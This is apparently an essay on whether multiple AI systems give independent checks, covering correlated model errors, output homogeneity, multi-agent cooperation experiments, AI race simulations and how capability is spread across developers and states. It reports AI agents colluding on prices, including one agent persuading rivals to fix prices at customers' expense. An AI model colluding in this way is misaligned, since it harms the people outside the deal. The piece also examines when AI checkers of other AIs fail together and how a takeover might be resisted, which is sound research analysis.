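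A formula from survey statistics turns the shared errors into a number of independent votes. With k judges and an average correlation r between their errors, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. By the same measure, human annotators were worth between about four and six. Kohli's items were often ambiguous, and some of the models are now old, but the pattern also appears on questions with official answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

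### Whether different developers make different mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison so far, covering the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that competition between developers may not automatically provide independent checks.

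Some wrong answers tempt people as well as models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the estimated similarity between models can almost vanish when researchers change the models, the questions or the definition of independence. For example, a test of very hard questions will produce many shared failures whatever the models are like. Kohli allowed for difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, and found that it explained only about 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall in the main test. With a finer measure, difficulty explained more of the shortfall, but still less than half.

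Pairs of models can also look more independent than the whole group is. Suppose each of three models fails on half of all questions, and each pair fails together on a quarter, as independent models would. With these same pairwise figures, all three models could fail together on the same quarter of the questions, or each pair could fail on a different quarter, so that at least one model is always right.

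Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about 5 per cent. This was more than twice as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. In a smaller group of 15 models, several ways of choosing which model to ask did almost no better than always asking the best one. These limits apply to systems that select one of the models' answers. Models that build on one another's partial work could in principle find an answer that none had alone, which is closer to how civilisation solves problems.

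People who want one AI to check another often recommend using different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models. If two systems wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

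If two systems each accept 25 per cent of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same 13 per cent of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, which lowers the correlation to 0.26, reduces this overlap to 11 per cent. Replacing it instead with a checker that accepts only 15 per cent of false claims reduces the overlap to 9 per cent, even if the correlation stays at 0.36.

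Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they read the models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a second way of reading the judgements, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. A checker's accuracy may therefore matter more than who made it, at least for accidental mistakes. Using models with different owners could still matter a lot if the danger is a hidden instruction that one company puts into its models.

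They also describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An auditor asks each system separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two systems accept both claims, each must be wrong about one of them. The method misses systems that get both answers wrong, because those answers are consistent with each other.

Results on other tasks vary. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the deviations of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers on its 62 tasks, had a correlation of only 0.12, while eight weaker models averaged 0.90 with one another. So the best models aren't always the most alike, though this is only one pair. Models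 also seem to differ in their priorities. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) inferred priorities from clinical decisions and found that the models differed from one another almost as much as the doctors did.

### Similar ideas in different words

Many of civilisation's problems have no known right answer, so it also matters whether AI systems come up with different ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that they mostly don't. For example, it reported that when 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor involving time, the answers formed two main clusters, in which time was a river or a weaver.

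Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of answers, followed by many less common comparisons, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. In data from the original team, the river appeared in 90 per cent of answers and the weaver in only 3 per cent. The answers were therefore highly concentrated on the river, rather than in the two clusters the original paper described.

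The similarity scores were also hard to interpret. The original paper counted two answers as very alike if they scored above 0.8, and about 61 per cent of pairs did. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even pairs with clearly different ideas passed this test 20 to 32 per cent of the time, because they dealt with the same topic in a similar style. Pairs in the original data still passed two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. A comparison with human answers would be the most useful, because people have likened time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but discarded them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

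Whether models are becoming more alike depends on what one measures. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, models from different companies gave increasingly similar answers, and the average distance between answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On a broader set of requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

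Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, used 25 measures of similarity instead of one. In comparisons between models, 21 of these changed significantly between 2024 and 2026, and on 14 of those the models became less similar. This does not flatly contradict Patel and colleagues, because the overall meaning of the models' answers still became more similar. Much of the remaining difference was in wording, layout and how answers began and ended. Such differences are less useful for problem-solving than differences in meaning, because presenting a bad plan differently does not improve it.

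When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, one measure of variety in the answers more than tripled, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Users who want different ideas may need to do more than ask for originality.

### A narrower range of research topics

A similar worry applies to science. The best figures come from a 2026 *Nature* study by Hao and colleagues, which covered 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects about 1.4 years earlier. But the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6 per cent, and scientists' engagement with one another's work fell by 22 per cent.

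The gains to individuals are probably overstated, since the scientists chose whether to use AI. The narrowing is small by comparison, and losing a twentieth of a field's range could be acceptable if progress on the rest were much faster. Which topics disappear matters more. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards subjects with plenty of data, so the lost topics may be new questions for which nobody has collected data yet.

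This narrowing happened without everyone using the same model. Most of the papers used older and more specialised forms of machine learning. Scientists with different tools can still crowd into the same well-documented fields, so a greater variety of AI systems might do little to widen the range of research unless funders also pay people to gather data on neglected questions.

James Evans co-wrote both the study and the essay in which he expects the next leap in intelligence to come from people and vast numbers of AI agents working together. The two views are compatible because a society can have far more minds at work and still need institutions that stop them from all working on the same thing.

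### Fishing, giving and fixing prices

Cooperation is easiest to test in a small artificial society. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues put five AI agents in charge of a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch and then talk to one another. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tonnes. Each agent can therefore catch ten tonnes a month indefinitely. If one takes 20 while the others keep to ten, the lake holds 80 tonnes at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, less than the 60 they want to catch.

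Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models of that time on this and two similar problems. Most groups used up the resource within the 12 simulated months, and even the best model made it last in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Groups did better when the agents could talk to one another, and when they were prompted to think about what would happen if everyone acted as they planned to. These models are far behind today's, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. The result about communication is more likely to hold for newer models, because groups of people also manage shared resources better when they can talk.

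Another 2024 experiment, by Vallinder and Hughes, tested whether cooperation could grow over generations. Twelve agents took turns giving some of their resources to another agent, who received twice the amount given. The more successful half then moved on to the next generation, and new agents could learn from their strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became steadily more generous, while groups of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not. The Claude groups did even better when agents could also spend resources to punish others.

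All the agents in a group were copies of the same model, so the experiment shows that copies of one company's AI can cooperate with each other, which would also be possible under a singleton. A balance of power requires cooperation between systems that have different owners and different instructions.

In markets, cooperation among AI systems can be bad for everyone else. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The agents could see past prices but could not send messages, and nobody told them to collude. They still settled on prices well above the competitive level. Small changes in the instructions affected prices, which were higher with a warning against undermining profits than with a note that undercutting a rival usually increases sales.

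More recent agents can do this openly. In February 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, reported on a game in which several agents ran competing vending machines and could email one another. The agents' instructions were to do whatever it took to make the most money. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to fix prices, and they raised their prices.

A coalition against a dominator would need to make and keep agreements, so these results are partly encouraging. But the customers took no part in the negotiation, and the agreement came at their expense. People could be in the same position if AI systems that can read each other's code made a deal without them.

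### How a few agents can change a convention

Large societies also rely on conventions that nobody designed, such as which side of the road to drive on. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested whether AI agents could develop them. Agents in groups of 24 to 200 met in random pairs, and each chose a name from a short list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent meetings and had no information about the rest of the group. Each group still settled on one name. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama.

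Groups of agents sometimes favoured a particular name even when the individual agents had shown no preference for it. So a company could test one agent, find no bias, and still get a biased result from a thousand of them.

The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. Once there were enough of them, the rest switched too, though the number needed varied widely between models. Reformers could use this to change a bad convention, but an owner with a minority of the agents might also be able to change a norm that protected everybody else. However, these agents had nothing to lose by switching names, and agents would have more reason to resist a new convention if it made them lose money or control.

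### People playing out an AI race

People can play the parts of governments and AI companies in a simulated AI race, since no experiment can put the real ones through a race several times. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* held between September 2020 and July 2024. In a typical game, eight to twelve players form four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. The teams choose policies and divide up their research effort, and they can keep some of these decisions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens next, sometimes by rolling dice.

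When research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. In quite a few games, the team in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying the most advanced AI. Players thus ran into the first-strike problem from the models without using a formula. Cyberattacks played a large part because teams could prepare them in secret. A visible military build-up was often less destabilising, perhaps because the other side could respond in time.

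Agreements to slow down or to develop the technology jointly were rare, and teams often broke them. The best outcomes followed years of trust-building and treaties with strict inspections. In almost every game, facilitators gave teams the option to delay their most advanced AI for safety reasons. No team took it, although many players knew a lot about AI risk.

Often, several teams reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. Each then rolled separately to determine whether its system was safe, and the game ended badly if any system was not. If every system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 80 per cent with one system but only 51 per cent with three. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue, by contrast, that more independent AIs raise the chance that at least one is on people's side. Whether having more systems helps depends on whether good ones can contain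 a bad one. The game's rules make this impossible, so its results are not evidence that real systems couldn't do it.

The final turn may also have made players less cooperative. Unlike a real government, a player who breaks a treaty in the last few minutes doesn't have to live with its neighbours afterwards. The game may therefore exaggerate late betrayals, although a government that believed the first advanced AI would settle everything might also think of its arrival as the last turn.

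Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the evidence. The findings are the recollections of the three people who ran the games, who had also helped design them, and only 17 of the 43 games have written records. Most players were in Britain, the United States or elsewhere in Europe, so when the Chinese team seemed more cautious than the American companies, this showed how those players imagined China. The games are better for finding possible routes to conflict than for estimating how likely each is.

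### Longer games with unequal players

An agent's behaviour in a simulated fishery depends on its training and instructions, not on a need for food. Owners with real money at stake may give their agents very different instructions from those a researcher would write. Language models are also trained on a lot of text about shared fisheries and price wars, so good behaviour in these familiar games may not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

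Most of these games are also short. Suppose a group of agents has a 1 per cent chance of a breakdown each month. It will get through a 12-month simulation 89 per cent of the time and look fairly stable, but its chance of avoiding a breakdown over 50 years is about 0.2 per cent. A balance of power that people could rely on would have to last much longer than these games, through many changes of models and owners. A one-year test can't show whether a system will last or fail within a decade.

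The biggest gap in these simulations is that they don't test agents of unequal strength. In the fishery, the giving game and the naming game, every agent had about the same ability and the same rights, and none could take over the others' resources by force. An arrangement that works among equals may fail once one of them no longer needs the rest. Researchers could test this now by giving one agent far more computing power, more copies of itself or a better model, and by including people who own something but are much slower than the agents. They could gradually increase the stronger agent's advantage and record when it stops keeping its agreements, and whether the others unite before or after it does. Such a test couldn't include a system more capable than any that exists today.

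## How capability is distributed among companies and countries now

Unlike the AI agents in most simulations, real developers don't start out equal. In late 2026 three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had the strongest released models. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, mostly came from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a ranking from 1 September in which closed models held the first four places and open-weight models the next four. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, counts only four substantive providers of closed models.

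### The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The scores below for both companies' models come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 169.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 176.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Anthropic model, August 2026 | 175.8 |
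| Unreleased Anthropic model, September 2026 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased Anthropic model, November 2026 | 186.3 |

Fable 5.2 is three points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's unreleased models gained 10.5 points between August and November, or 3.5 a month. At that pace, three points equals a little less than a month of progress. The real gap may be smaller, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal set-up but tested OpenAI's models as they are available to the public. On Epoch AI's own index, the two models are roughly tied.

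Both companies have also published their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* points out that these losses don't show which company is ahead, because the companies measure them on different data. Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect what later training adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4.5 scored 137.

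### How far behind open-weight models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimates each open-weight model's lag by counting back from its release date to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. The scores come from an index designed for comparing models over time.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
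| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The lag also grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model had not changed. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December. By this measure, China is about three months ahead of the United States in open-weight models and about three months behind the best American closed models.

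Other tests give different lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a wider gap in computer security skills. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests probably give a better estimate of the lag on unfamiliar work, because developers can tune models for public tests, whose questions can also end up in training data.

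The trend is even harder to establish. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the lag peaking at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and later falling as low as 2.2 months. Yet the comparison of 17 benchmarks found the gap at its smallest around January 2025, a month after that peak, when DeepSeek released R1. A single release can change the measured gap, and so can the choice of tests. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI industry, argues against tracking the gap over the years with a fixed set of benchmarks, because a test that every new model passes can't show a gap.

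Using METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete, Mozilla found that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months. It also found that task length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. I don't put much weight on that calculation, because trends fitted to so few models change easily, and Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up".

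### Models that the public can't use

All these lags compare release dates. For a balance of power it matters more when each developer could first use a model itself:

real lag = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

The delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Suppose a follower releases its model 64 days after the leader. If the leader waited 60 days to release its finished model and the follower waited 20, the real lag, measured from when each finished its model, is 104 days.

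Anthropic's unreleased September model scored higher than Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Its unreleased November model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, more than twice the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's best released models. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November, with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, but Anthropic had no index score for it. Outsiders therefore can't tell which company had the stronger system internally.

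November may have been unusual. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton calculated that the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models averaged about 5 points from late February to late September. The gap jumps when the company finishes a model and shrinks when it releases one.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap between companies' internal and public models to widen, because a release takes work on safeguards, legal questions and products, which slows a company that mainly wants its AI to build better AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a new model to develop a stronger one. Patel would also require public access to the model during that period.

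This would make hidden leads much shorter, but it would also give rivals more to copy and criminals better tools. Patel replies that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build its own successor, and that released models could refuse to help with advanced AI research. The first reply is strong if the concern is an AI that disobeys, but weaker if the concern is misuse, because a company can trust its own staff with a tool it wouldn't give to everyone.

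### Computing power and spending

More than 60 very large AI data centres were operating or under construction in July 2026, according to Epoch AI figures reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Together they had the capacity of about 12 million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 27 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of about 44 million. The United States had most of the top 60 sites and China had three.

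China has three of the 60 sites, which suggests that it would find it much harder to match the largest American projects than to match American models from a few months ago. The number of sites doesn't measure China's share of the world's computing power, because the sites differ in size and nearly three-quarters of the total is outside them.

Other countries can still build their own models. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published everything, including the training data. Nobody can withdraw that model from Switzerland, though it wouldn't help much against a hostile system from one of the leading developers.

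The seven largest known training runs all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, according to Our World in Data, which uses Epoch's estimates. The largest was GPT-6 Astra's, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. However, about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest.

In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, and in November it committed to buying another $38 billion from Amazon. Anthropic agreed in November to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. These commitments cover several years and reflect what the companies expected to need, not what they have used.

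### Whether better algorithms help leaders or followers

Computing power may not decide everything. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in AI's abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in one training run.

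The statement covers only most models, so the Fable models could have used more computing, as a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes. We therefore can't conclude that Anthropic's best model needed less computing than OpenAI's.

Even so, many organisations could train a model using 10²⁶ operations. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. About 32,000 of them, fewer than one in a thousand of the world's total, could finish the run in three months. Algorithms also spread more easily than data centres, because employees can take ideas with them when they change jobs.

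Finding the algorithms is another matter. Researchers have to test their ideas, and Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

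A follower with as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of the computing power would progress about 35 per cent as fast. If AI does nearly all the research, the research labour also runs on chips. A follower with a tenth of the leader's labour and computing power would progress only 10 per cent as fast, so a shortage of chips would slow a follower more once research is automated.

Some algorithms also work better at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. A follower who copied the technique would gain less than the leader unless it could also afford the larger run.

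Algorithmic progress thus lowers the cost of reaching a level that somebody else has already reached, but getting there first remains expensive. It helps followers catch up in released models while favouring concentration at the frontier, and that concentration will probably grow as AI takes over more of the research. Secrecy also matters, because followers can only copy what they can find out.

### Many models, fewer independent powers

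Hundreds of open-weight models exist, but people can't use a model to resist anyone unless they can keep it running. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, including Google's. TSMC's factories depend on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make.

The developers also share cloud providers and investors. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of it, and three weeks later Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, sells computing to OpenAI and publishes Ergo. Google owns part of Anthropic, supplies it with chips and competes with it.

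A calculation that economists use for markets shows how much it can matter when one supplier or government has power over several developers. Suppose four developers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of all capability. The effective number of equal competitors is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, here about 3.3. If one supplier could shut down the two largest developers, they would count as a single block of 70 per cent, and the number would fall to about 1.9. If one government could give orders to all four, the number would be one.

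These figures describe the worst case. A cloud provider that cut off its biggest customers would lose a great deal of money, and developers protect themselves by buying from several providers. A shared supplier can even help keep a balance of power by refusing chips to a developer that tries to seize power, but then somebody needs to limit the supplier's power too. The three leading developers are all American, so the balance between them depends heavily on one government. There may therefore be only two large independent powers where world domination is concerned, the United States and China.

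### Outside evaluators with inside access

Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that these evaluators track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

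The best test so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

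In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

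METR could publish this disagreement, but it couldn't stop Anthropic from doing anything. Its work also depended on the company's consent. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it dropped a planned check midway through the work. That check, one of the three things Anthropic had proposed to measure, would have covered how it split computing between safety and capabilities. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies later if it criticises redactions. A legal right of entry would remove that pressure, and a regulator could act on what the evaluators found.

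### Published weights

Published weights can stop a developer from cutting off its customers, because anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it. They also limit prices. Mozilla found that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader and cost 60 per cent as much. Published weights also let outsiders study a capable system, or use it for defence, a few months after the leading models reach that level.

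Users still need hardware. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.1 terabytes at one byte each, or the memory of about 14 H100 chips. A hospital or university could run that much hardware, but a household couldn't. Users also depend on companies to keep publishing models. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the full data recipe, so others can run and modify these models but can't rebuild them from scratch.

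Governments could also ban the publication of model weights. Mozilla reports that the US government considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The argument for a ban is that nobody can recall published weights, and criminals can remove a model's safeguards. Open weights help protect people from losing access to AI, but they offer much less protection against a leading company or country whose best model is still secret.

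### Government powers over developers

States have the strongest checks on companies, since they can inspect, fine or close them and control their supplies. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the limits several times. Such controls can slow a rival that needs huge numbers of chips, but they do less against one that can train a strong model with fewer. They also depend on cooperation from Taiwan and the Netherlands and on catching smugglers.

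Laws that use training compute to decide which models to cover have a similar weakness. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which most of the 2026 Claude models didn't reach. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish recommends lowering it to 10²⁵ for large developers and considering what models can do. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of most competitors', which makes the recommendation more believable.

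In a shortform post, backslashN worries that plans for international agreements to monitor large computing clusters assume that smaller, unmonitored ones can't produce dangerous systems. Inspectors who watched only the 60 largest sites would miss about 73 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

A government that can stop a developer can also take over its models. Whether people should welcome strong state powers therefore depends on how well courts, legislatures and foreign governments could restrain the state.

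### How quickly the distribution could change

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If a leader 64 days ahead stopped completely for six weeks and its rival did not, the lead would fall to 22 days. Anthropic's delay covers only one stage of training, so the effect will be smaller, but one company's decision can still change the gap more than months of steady progress by the others.

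A financial crash could change the distribution just as fast. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those in the history of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals. Fewer companies would then own models that are as capable as before.

A three-point gap in November could mean that the leader is pulling away or that a follower is closing in. Outsiders could find out which by regularly testing every developer's best internal model in the same way. The results wouldn't show whether the followers would act together against a leader, because none of them has yet had to make that choice.
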